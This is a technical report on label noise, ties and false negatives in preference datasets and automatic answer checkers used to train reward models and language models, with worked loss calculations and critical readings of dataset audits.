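# False Negatives and Label Noise in Preference Data for Reward Models

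## Preference pairs, reward models and what counts as a false negative

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use this score as a stand-in for human judgement and adjust a language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, and an annotator (a person or an AI system) has marked one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Training raises the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones.

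Many of these labels are less reliable than their use in training implies. The rejected response may be better than the chosen one, equally good, or slightly worse but still usable. When training treats an acceptable response as a negative example, that response is a false negative, a term from classification and medical testing. The harm it does depends on whether and how the label is wrong, and on how the training procedure uses the label.

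### How a label becomes a gradient

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference pairs for InstructGPT. Contractors saw four to nine responses to a prompt, rated each from 1 to 7 for overall quality, and then ranked them. OpenAI split each ranking into all its pairs, so nine responses gave up to 36. It encouraged contractors to mark responses of similar quality as tied, but dropped the tied pairs before training. The loss used only which response ranked higher in each remaining pair, not the ratings.

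To learn from an order, a network needs a link between scores and preferences. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the canonical basis for a reward model. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength and that observed preferences reflect those strengths with some noise. Let m be the margin, meaning the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The probability that a judge prefers the chosen response is then

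σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a margin of 2 gives 0.88, and a margin of −2 gives 0.12. Training minimises the loss −log σ(m), which is small when the model assigns a high probability to the label.

The derivative of this loss with respect to the margin m is −σ(−m). It is negative for every value of m, so each gradient descent step widens the margin in favour of the labelled winner. The gradient is larger when the model disagrees with the label. At m = 2, where the model agrees, the derivative is −0.119. At m = −2, where the model ranks the pair the other way, it is −0.881, more than seven times as large. This is useful when the label is right, but it also means that a wrong label produces the largest gradients on pairs the model had ranked correctly.

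Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can do without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the language model on the pairs directly and uses an implicit reward,

β log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π_θ the model in training, π_ref a frozen reference model and β a constant that sets the scale. A response has a positive implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model. The margin m is the difference between the two implicit rewards, and the loss is again −log σ(m). A bad label therefore affects the margin in DPO as it does in a reward model, except that the scores are now made of probabilities, so the gradient acts to raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*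 (2024) points out that DPO makes larger updates on pairs where the implicit rewards favor the rejected response, which can do damage if the label is wrong or the two responses are close.

Neither version of the loss determines the absolute level of the scores. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the margin unchanged, so scores of 5 and 4 fit a label exactly as well as scores of −5 and −6. Rafailov and colleagues state in a lemma that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A preference label therefore ranks one response below another but doesn't show whether either is good.

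### Three ways for a rejected response to be acceptable

Suppose that a user asks at what temperature water boils on a mountain 3,000 metres high. The answer is about 90 °C.

An annotator might choose a confident "100 °C, as everywhere" over a hesitant "around 90 °C, I think". The label is then flipped, because the rejected response is the better one. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) attribute unreliable labels to superficial cues such as length and confident wording, as well as to disagreement between annotators and the biases of AI judges.

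Both responses might also give 90 °C in slightly different words. The pair is then a tie, and neither order is right. If the form requires a winner, the annotator has to choose one for some other reason.

In the remaining case, the rejected response is worse than the chosen one but still good enough. The chosen response gives 90 °C and explains that air pressure falls with altitude, while the rejected response gives only the number. The pair label is correct, and a reward model that scores the explanation higher has learned the right preference, but it would be a mistake to later treat the rejected response as bad.

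Developers can easily misread a rejected response as a bad one. Some training methods, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), learn from single responses that annotators have marked as desirable or undesirable. A developer who fills those categories by splitting preference pairs labels every rejected response undesirable, even one that scored 6 out of 7 and lost to a 7. DPO comes closer to treating rejected responses as bad than a separate reward model does, because its gradient acts directly on the rejected response's probability. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* notes that the loss does not stop that probability from falling further once it is already low.

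The direction of a pair is thus separate from the quality of its responses. Cho and colleagues rely on this in their method, which estimates whether the order of a pair is right, reversed or uninformative, without judging whether either response is good in itself. Two equally bad responses form a tie whose label carries no information, but the pair contains no false negative because the rejected response is not acceptable. Cho and colleagues also use "tie" somewhat more broadly than this report does, including pairs for which the model's current margin gives too little evidence of direction. Whether a pair is a tie in this broader sense depends on the state of training as much as on the responses.

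### One pair in numbers

The loss −log σ(m) treats the label as certain. A soft label replaces the certainty with a target probability q that the chosen response is better, and the loss becomes

−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m),

whose derivative is σ(m) − q. A hard label is the special case q = 1. The idea is as old as modern preference learning. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and when someone called two clips equally good they stored a target of one half for each.

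If the model currently scores the two responses in a pair 3 and 1, then m = 2 and σ(m) = 0.881. The derivative should depend on the truth about the pair, as it does with the correct target, but with the hard label it is always the same.

| Truth about the pair | Correct target q | Derivative, hard label | Derivative, correct target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every careful judge prefers the rejected response | 0 | −0.119 | +0.881 |
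| True tie | 0.5 | −0.119 | +0.381 |
| Nine judges in ten prefer the chosen response | 0.9 | −0.119 | −0.019 |

For the true tie, one gradient step of size 1 under the hard label moves the two scores from 3 and 1 to 3.119 and 0.881, so the gap between two equally good responses grows from 2 to about 2.24. Under the soft label of 0.5, the same step moves the scores to 2.619 and 1.381, and the gap shrinks to about 1.24. Further steps with the soft label would bring the gap to zero. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives zero as the ideal DPO margin for a pair with a true preference probability of one half. Further steps with the hard label would keep widening the gap. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) explains that this holds for all hard labels, because a model reaches a target probability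 of 1 only at an infinite margin.

The bottom row of the table shows the pair from the mountain example, in which the rejected response is worse but good enough. The hard label ranks the two responses correctly, but training on it pushes their rewards too far apart.

### When arbitrary labels cancel out

Ties do no lasting harm when there are many labels and annotators settle them by tossing a fair coin, because about half of the labels push each way. Suppose that N annotators compare responses A and B, and k of them pick A. The derivative, averaged over the labels, is σ(m) − k/N, where m is now the score of A minus the score of B, so training converges where σ(m) equals k/N. With a fair coin and 1,000 labels, k/N is within about 0.03 of one half in 95 cases out of 100, which keeps the fitted margin within about 0.13 of zero.

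With a single label, k/N is either 0 or 1 and no finite margin satisfies the condition. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options. The first has a true reward of 1, the other two have a true reward of 0, and the data compare the first option with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. The first option wins that single comparison with probability 0.73. Either way, the fitted gap between the two grows without limit, and in the 27% of cases where the first option loses, the third is ranked best. If the two were truly tied, each outcome would be equally likely and both would be wrong. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) states that when the data record one comparison per prompt, the fitted reward gap must grow without limit, and the language model overfits however strongly the developer penalises departure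 from the reference model.

In these examples, each option's score can change independently. A real reward model computes scores from shared parameters, which offers some protection. If the labels on tied pairs are random, no feature of the text predicts them, so over thousands of such pairs their effects on any shared feature roughly cancel, even if each pair has only one label. This protection lasts until the network starts to memorise individual pairs, which happened quickly when OpenAI trained the InstructGPT reward model for more than one pass over the comparisons. Even a single pass caused overfitting when OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all rankings together, because each response then appeared in as many as eight separate updates. OpenAI therefore processed all the pairs from each prompt together and stopped after one pass.

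Ties have a different effect when annotators break them by length or style, because the reward model learns that habit as part of the reward. If annotators pick the longer response in 80% of ties, length predicts the label, and the loss is lowest when the model gives the longer of two equally good responses a margin of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. More pairs only make that estimate more precise. Extra labels from annotators with the same habit don't help, and neither does stopping early, since the preference for length is a real regularity in the data that the model can learn without memorising individual labels.

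### Two models of label noise

The Bradley–Terry model allows for some inconsistency among judges. At a true margin of 1, a label has a 27% chance of favouring the weaker response, and the fitted scores are still accurate with enough data. Noise models describe errors beyond this inconsistency, and research on preference data mostly uses two of them.

The simpler one assumes random flips at a single rate. After a judgement that follows Bradley–Terry, something reverses the label with probability ε, the flip rate, whatever the prompt and the responses. If p is the probability that an undisturbed judge would prefer a given response, the probability of a label in its favour is

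(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

Christiano and colleagues used a version of this in 2017. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to a flip rate of 5%, since half of random answers are right by chance. They added this assumption because the error probability under Bradley–Terry approaches zero as the reward gap grows (at a gap of 10 it is about 1 in 22,000), whereas people keep making mistakes no matter how obvious the answer is.

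The expression above exceeds one half by (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so as long as ε is below one half, label flips move every preference closer to indifference without reversing any.

The other model is instance-dependent noise, in which the probability of an error varies with the prompt and the responses. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, keep the same formula but give each pair its own ε. They estimate it from the length of the responses, how improbable the text is under the language model, and the implicit rewards, because they expect long or convoluted answers to be harder to judge. If a pair's ε is above one half, its labels are more often wrong than right, and collecting more labels of the same kind would only reinforce the wrong order. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) instead has annotators say which of two preference pairs shows the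 stronger preference, and simulates mistakes that become more likely as the two strengths get closer.

The formula of Xu and colleagues cannot represent annotators who settle ties by length. Its features stay the same when the two responses swap places, so ε measures how error-prone a pair is, not which response the errors favour. For an exact tie, p is one half, and the formula returns one half for any ε. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) simulated directional noise by flipping labels according to response length, so that shorter responses tended to win. The test used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and a dialogue dataset from Anthropic. Once the flip rate reached 20%, Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO designed to withstand noisy pairs, predicted preferences less accurately than plain DPO. Here, protection against noise reduced accuracy because the errors favoured shorter responses, though the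 evidence comes from one small model in a paper that promotes a competing method.

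## What audits of preference datasets find

Correcting for wrong labels requires some idea of how common they are, and the oldest evidence is how often annotators agree. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work by OpenAI and Anthropic and put agreement between crowdworkers at about 60% to 70%, compared with the 50% expected if they chose at random.

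These figures are compatible with very different amounts of error. If every pair has a better response and each annotator independently picks it with probability p, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 60% to 70% then means that 18% to 28% of individual labels are flipped. But the same agreement could arise with no flipped labels if 60% to 80% of the pairs were ties, and annotators chose at random on those and always recognised the better response in the rest. Annotators may also agree because they share a habit, such as favouring long answers, whether or not they are right.

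Ties are common when annotators can declare them. MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 pairs, each labeled by two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 26% of the labels in a length-filtered version of the dataset are ties.

### What a label checker flags

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked five public datasets for wrong labels, rather than measuring how often people disagree. They used Cleanlab, an open-source library that flags a label when a classifier predicts a different one with enough confidence.

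| Dataset | Annotators | Samples | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues treat these shares as estimates of noise, and their training method, SelectiveRM, uses them to decide how much data to leave out. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used 2022 dataset of conversations, that would be nearly two labels in five.

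But the shares are probably not error rates for preference pairs, because the checker seems to have judged responses one at a time. In the paper, a sample is a prompt with one response and a score. For HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, the score is a rating of helpfulness, overall quality or severity of harm, which Pan and colleagues turn into a yes-or-no label by splitting it at the median. They do not explain how they labelled HH-RLHF and SHP. But the public training set of HH-RLHF has 160,800 pairs, exactly half the number of samples in the table, which suggests that they split each pair and labelled one response good and the other bad.

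If so, the checker would flag many labels even in a perfect dataset. Suppose each response's quality is a random number between 0 and 1, and annotators always choose the better of two. A classifier that measures quality perfectly but scores one response at a time is most accurate when it predicts "chosen" above 0.5 and "rejected" below. It still contradicts a quarter of the labels, because in half of the pairs both responses fall on the same side of 0.5, and it gets one of the two wrong. If it flags a label only when it gives the opposite label a probability of at least two thirds, it flags one in nine. Half of these flags fall on good responses that were correctly rejected in favor of better ones.

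Real data could easily produce more of these flags. Two responses to the same prompt are often similar, while prompts vary widely in difficulty, so a response's quality may be a poor predictor of whether it was chosen. In a dataset with equal numbers of chosen and rejected responses, a classifier that learned nothing would contradict half of the labels, and the figure for SHP is close to half.

More direct evidence also suggests that 39% is too high for the pairs in HH-RLHF, at least if the errors are random. With 39% of labels reversed at random, even a perfect judge would match only 61% of held-out labels. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on HH-RLHF with DPO and found that it predicted 72% of the test set labels. This argument doesn't apply to systematic errors, such as a preference for longer answers.

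The same caution applies to the low shares in the table. They mean that a classifier could usually predict from the text whether a response was rated high or low, but they don't measure how often an annotator would put two similar responses in the right order.

### A committee of reward models

Yeh and colleagues audited HH-RLHF pair by pair, which avoids the problem of judging single responses. They counted how many of eight reward models, all with high scores on the standard benchmark RewardBench, scored the chosen response above the rejected one. All eight contradicted the label in 7.11% of pairs, and five to seven contradicted it in another 18.66%, so a majority contradicted the label in 25.77% of pairs. All eight matched the label in 37.07%.

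A majority of the committee disagreed with 39% of the labels in the part of the dataset where annotators compared responses for harmlessness, and with 21% in the part about helpfulness.

Wang and colleagues had reached a similar total with a different detector. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and found that the average margin was negative for about 25% of the training pairs. They then sorted a validation set by margin and compared the original labels with GPT-4's judgements. The two matched only 16% of the time in the group with the lowest margins, and 54% of the time in the group with margins nearest zero, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

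Reward models can misjudge what people prefer, so Yeh and colleagues also had people judge the pairs. They sampled 40 pairs from each of four groups, ranging from pairs where no reward model in the committee matched the original label to pairs where all of them did. Three annotators judged each pair, choosing the better response or marking both as good or both as bad, and explained their answers. The more reward models matched the original label, the more often the annotators agreed with it. When no reward model matched it, the annotators usually thought the rejected response was better.

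Yeh and colleagues used these judgements and explanations to derive six causes of unreliable labels. The table gives the share of each cause in three sets of problem cases.

| Cause | No reward model supports the label | Both responses bad | Annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake by the original annotator | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question with a subjective answer | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
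| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful advice in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

In a typical clear mistake, a user likes the idea of board games for a date and asks for other activities. The chosen response suggests board games again, while the rejected one offers dancing, hiking and cooking. For a subjective question such as a request for travel tips, one response may recommend shopping and the other a zoo, and the better answer depends on the traveller. Annotators with different criteria may disagree about whether a direct answer is better than a follow-up question. Annotators with different thresholds see the same strengths and flaws but weigh them differently, so one calls both responses bad and another finds one good enough. In such cases, whether the rejected response is a false negative depends on who judges it.

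The last two causes result from the forced choice. If both responses explain how to cheat in an exam, neither is less harmful, but the original annotators still had to pick one. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding a "both are bad" option and dropping the pairs that receive it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) similarly removes a pair if any annotator judges that neither response is valid. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), another audit of HH-RLHF, also found toxic material in the dataset and "vague" pairs whose responses even people struggle to tell apart.

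The 64% in the first row covers only pairs for which the whole committee and at least two of the three annotators opposed the label. The percentages in that column are consistent with 33 such pairs among the 40 sampled, with 21 of the 33 being clear mistakes. If so, only about half of the sampled pairs that all eight reward models opposed were clear mistakes. The paper's later claim that 64% of human mistakes fall into this group is different and does not follow from the table.

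### Source-Aware Cleaning

Yeh and colleagues based an automatic method, Source-Aware Cleaning, on their findings. It reverses every label that all eight reward models contradict, on the assumption that most of these labels are mistakes. In the harmlessness data, it removes pairs where only one to three reward models support the label, because annotators often found both responses in these pairs bad. It leaves all other pairs unchanged, including those on which people disagree for reasons of taste.

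They then trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, with DPO on the cleaned and the original data and had GPT-4o compare the answers to 100 test prompts. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time, more than with any of the ten other cleaning methods they tried. With three other training methods instead of DPO, it won or tied 71% to 73% of the time. A reward model from outside the committee also generally scored it higher than models trained on data cleaned by the other methods.

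The improvement is probably real, but its size is hard to estimate. A rate that counts ties as successes would exceed 50% even for two identical models, and with 100 prompts the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. Accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but Yeh and colleagues measured each model on its own test set. If the committee also cleaned the second test set, it removed many uncertain pairs and reversed labels it disagreed with, which would make the remaining labels easier to predict.

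Cleaning can also discard judgements that were unusual but not mistaken. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of cleaning methods for preference data, warns that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints or add biases. How serious this is depends on how much disagreement comes from error.

### Disagreement about taste and ambiguous requests

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual annotators' labels in MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, so the difference between an annotator's ratings of two responses shows which one they preferred. The paper calls a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref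 pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better than the other.

To find out why, they developed a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs per dataset, and three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each. A pair could have several causes. The most common cause was length, which played a role in 38% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting played a role in 20% and 32%, and ambiguous requests in 20% and 22%. For example, one HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a database server, and one response describes what such a server does while the other imitates its command line.

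Mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, played a role in 14% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures are the closest the study has to an annotator error rate, since some annotators presumably missed mistakes that others caught, but they also include pairs where everyone saw the mistake and disagreed about how much it mattered. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and that more than 75% of it involves factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request.

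That conclusion applies only to pairs that annotators disagree on. If all four annotators miss the same false claim, the pair looks like a clear case. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* lists gaps in knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases among the reasons that human labels go wrong, and people who share a gap in knowledge will tend to make the same mistake. So taste may explain most disagreement while errors are still common in the labels that annotators agree on.

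When annotators' tastes differ, majority voting creates false negatives, because the losing response is acceptable to the annotators who voted for it but the majority label omits their votes. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on the majority labels in MultiPref. The model gave its preferred response an average win probability of 79% on pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, and 66% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. On pairs where annotators favored opposite responses, its score gaps were similar to those in the first group.

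A published preference dataset may show less disagreement than its annotators recorded. NVIDIA's original release of HelpSteer2 left out about 2,000 of 12,000 pairs because their annotators disagreed too much, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* keeps only the three most similar labels for each pair.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether annotators who disagree each have a firm opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, they argue that measurement validity is "logically prior to preference aggregation", meaning that developers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before deciding how to combine those preferences.

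Their most striking examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. One annotator saw the same greeting and the same polite reply three times and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They judged that the content gave no basis for a preference in 25 of these cases, and that the annotator had formed a preference on the spot in 14. For instance, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, and may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. Because the 44 cases were selected for inconsistency, they don't show how common the problem is.

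*PluriHarms* (2026) is a dataset in which annotators in the United States rated how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters in this dataset changes the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

An appendix gives smaller numbers from simulations that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and compared their majority verdict with the full pool's. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when the raters came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The paper does not reconcile these counts with the headline figure. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine both simulations and overstate the filter's effect.

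It is also unclear whether the filter removes the worse raters. Ghafouri and colleagues call raters inconsistent if their ratings vary as much within a theme, such as privacy, as across random sets of prompts. That would describe someone who answers at random, but also someone who carefully separates mild requests from grave ones within every theme. The less consistent half rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, so removing them makes the verdicts stricter, but not necessarily more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

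These findings may not apply fully to preference pairs, because the participants rated single items on a long scale, and in PluriHarms they rated prompts without seeing a response. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their doubts apply most to close pairs and contested values, where asking the same annotator a second time could show that a label is arbitrary.

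### AI annotators

Labels from AI systems look more reliable than human labels by the usual measure, agreement between annotators. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, compared annotators on 300 prompts with two responses each. People agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, and language models more than 90%. If the models made their mistakes independently, 90% agreement would imply that only about 5% of their labels were wrong.

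AI judges are likely to make the same mistakes, however, because language models learn from similar text and developers often train them on each other's output. Pan and colleagues mention that AI judges tend to favour wordy answers with factual errors. Several judges with that tendency would agree on the pairs it causes them to get wrong.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested AI judges on pairs of responses that people disagreed about and found that the judges consistently picked a winner. In an existing benchmark, the judges also penalized models for refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification of unclear ones, although people disagree about whether such responses are better. Replacing several human annotators with an AI would therefore produce a firm label where human labels would have shown a difference in taste.

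Consistent labeling also makes a dataset look more accurate in an automatic audit, because a classifier can easily learn a consistent annotator's habits and will then contradict few of the labels. If an AI system always chose the longer response, a checker such as Cleanlab would find almost nothing to flag. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, so the low share flagged there, 6%, could mean that the ratings are accurate or only that they are predictable.

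The same problem affects the evidence for cleaning human labels. Yeh and colleagues say that reward models like those in their committee are typically trained on datasets such as UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o judged the models trained on the cleaned labels. When the committee reverses a human label and GPT-4o prefers the model trained on the reversal, the human annotator may have made a mistake. But the committee and GPT-4o may also agree because the committee learned its preferences from an earlier version of GPT-4o.

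## Correct answers marked wrong by automatic checks

In mathematics and programming, a program can often label responses in place of a human or AI annotator, by comparing a final answer with a reference answer or running code against tests. Developers use these labels directly as rewards in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but the labels can also be used to build preference pairs. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 responses to each prompt, checked them with tools such as unit tests and text matching, and paired correct responses with incorrect ones. They used the pairs to evaluate reward models, but the same method could generate training data.

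A checker can reject a correct answer, which is a false negative, or accept a wrong one, which is a false positive. A developer can measure the two rates separately by giving the checker answers known to be correct and counting the rejections, then giving it answers known to be wrong and counting the acceptances. This doesn't work for subjective preferences, because they have no known correct answer.

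### From checker errors to pair labels

Suppose half of the responses to a prompt are correct, and the checker rejects 20% of the correct ones and accepts 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 responses, it accepts 40 correct and 5 wrong ones, and rejects 10 correct and 45 wrong ones. If correctness is all that matters, pairing a random accepted response with a random rejected one gives the following mix.

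| Chosen response | Rejected response | Share of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 72.7% | Right |
| Correct | Correct | 16.2% | Tie, with a false negative |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9.1% | Tie |
| Wrong | Correct | 2.0% | Flipped |

A label is flipped only when the checker rejects the correct answer and accepts the wrong one in the same pair, so a checker that never accepts wrong answers never flips a label. Most of the bad labels are ties, and a loss that corrects for a single flip rate does not model them well.

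The share of rejected responses that are actually correct also depends on how easy the prompt is. If 90% of responses are correct and the checker rejects a tenth of the correct ones and all of the wrong ones, 9 of every 19 rejected responses are correct. Frick and colleagues generally discarded prompts where more than 90% or fewer than 10% of responses were correct, to avoid easy questions and lucky guesses. The 90% cutoff also removes the prompts where a rejection is most likely to be a mistake.

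### Correct answers in an unexpected form

Rule-based checkers mostly make mistakes by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at least 99% of the mathematical answers these checkers accept are correct, but that they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers.

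In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for false negatives in a dataset of more than 250,000 mathematical problems. They generated four responses to each problem and collected 226,000 that Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, had rejected even though they gave an answer in the required box. Two language models then reviewed these responses, and both judged 87,000 (38.5%) correct. A manual check of 200 of those 87,000 found one mistake. The most common cause of the false negatives was a difference in language, where the response or the reference answer contained ordinary words. Differences in formatting and notation came next.

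The 38.5% is a share of rejections, not of all the model's responses, as the abstract describes it. The false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, must be much lower. The model gave four responses to each problem, about a million in total. If nearly all of them had a boxed answer and the accepted ones were correct, the checker rejected about one correct answer in ten, which fits the range Gupta and Joshi give.

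Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection is certainly an error and no judge is needed. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, although Xin tested each one only on the kinds of rewriting it is supposed to handle. Two of the four were the same library, Math-Verify, with different settings. With the default settings, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. These percentages are not error rates for training data, because real models don't produce every rewriting equally often.

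Xin also tested for false positives by changing whole-number answers by one. Three checkers rejected all the altered answers. The fourth, which allows a relative error of 0.01%, accepted every altered answer when the correct value was 10,000 or more, so it treated 10,001 as equal to 10,000.

Some checks rule out false negatives by design. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) considers programs that test only for conditions every correct solution must meet. Failing such a test is evidence of an error, but an incorrect solution may still pass. The paper notes that a language model used as the checker, by contrast, may reject valid solutions.

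Checker errors also differ from random flips in that they recur when the same answer is checked again. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which studies weak tests for code, points out that a test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time. The same is true of a rule that rejects a correct answer because of a full stop. As with annotators who favour long answers, repeating the check can't average out the error, and a reward model could learn to favour the format the checker accepts.

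### A second checker for rejected answers

Xu and colleagues also studied how false negatives affect RLVR. A common method, group relative policy optimization, samples several answers to a problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If the checker rejects every answer, all the rewards are equal and the problem provides no training signal. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected every answer for 50% of problems, compared with 35% for the language-model judges.

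TinyV is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to recognise correct answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. It runs only after a rejection and adds about 6% overhead to training. On a new benchmark of 250 problems whose answers are difficult to verify, adding TinyV raised the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model from 58.6% to 68.7%, and of another from 62.7% to 69.1%. Results on three standard benchmarks were mixed, with both models gaining one percentage point on MATH and each losing about one point on one of the other two.

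A second checker that only overturns rejections can reduce false negatives but can also add false positives. Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers TinyV accepts. Such false positives may explain why TinyV did less well in the experiments in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The table gives average accuracy on six mathematical benchmarks after training with a rule-based checker, with TinyV overturning rejections, and with a correction that uses TinyV only to estimate the false-negative rate.

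| Model | Rules only | TinyV overturns rejections | TinyV estimates the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

For three of the four models, letting TinyV overturn rejections gave worse results than using the rules alone. The training data may partly explain this. Xu and colleagues deliberately trained on problems that had produced false negatives. Cai and colleagues used the DeepScaleR dataset, whose answers Xu and colleagues describe as easy to verify, so a second checker has fewer errors to fix.

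### Correcting for two unequal error rates

Cai and colleagues call the false-positive rate ρ₀ and the false-negative rate ρ₁. If both are constant, the average reward that the checker gives an answer is

ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × true reward,

where the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7.

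Their backward correction reverses this by subtracting ρ₀ from the observed reward and dividing by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. In the example, accepted answers receive 9/7 and rejected ones −1/7. The average reward is then 0.8 × 9/7 − 0.2 × 1/7 = 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 × 9/7 − 0.9 × 1/7 = 0 for a wrong one. The correction becomes unstable when the checker is poor. With ρ₀ = 0.4 and ρ₁ = 0.5, the rewards would be 6 and −4, so a single error would have a large effect.

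The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ₁. It multiplies the gradient by ρ₁ for an accepted answer and by ρ₁ − 1 for a rejected one. In the example, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. They average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for correct answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong answers. Training therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers, which raises the probability of correct ones.

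To estimate the false-negative rate, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV. Suppose the rules accept 600 of 1,000 answers, and TinyV overturns 8 of 40 sampled rejections. Then about 80 of the 400 rejected answers are correct, so the false-negative rate is 80/680, or about 12%. This calculation assumes that all accepted answers are correct and that TinyV makes no mistakes. In the table above, the forward correction with rates estimated this way beat the rules alone by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points.

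The reason a correction should help is less clear. Constant error rates weaken the training signal without changing its average direction, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning. A correction could still help because training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and a weaker reward counts for less against that penalty. Cai and colleagues also have to keep the usual normalisation of rewards from cancelling their corrections, so the corrected and uncorrected runs may differ in more than their treatment of noise.

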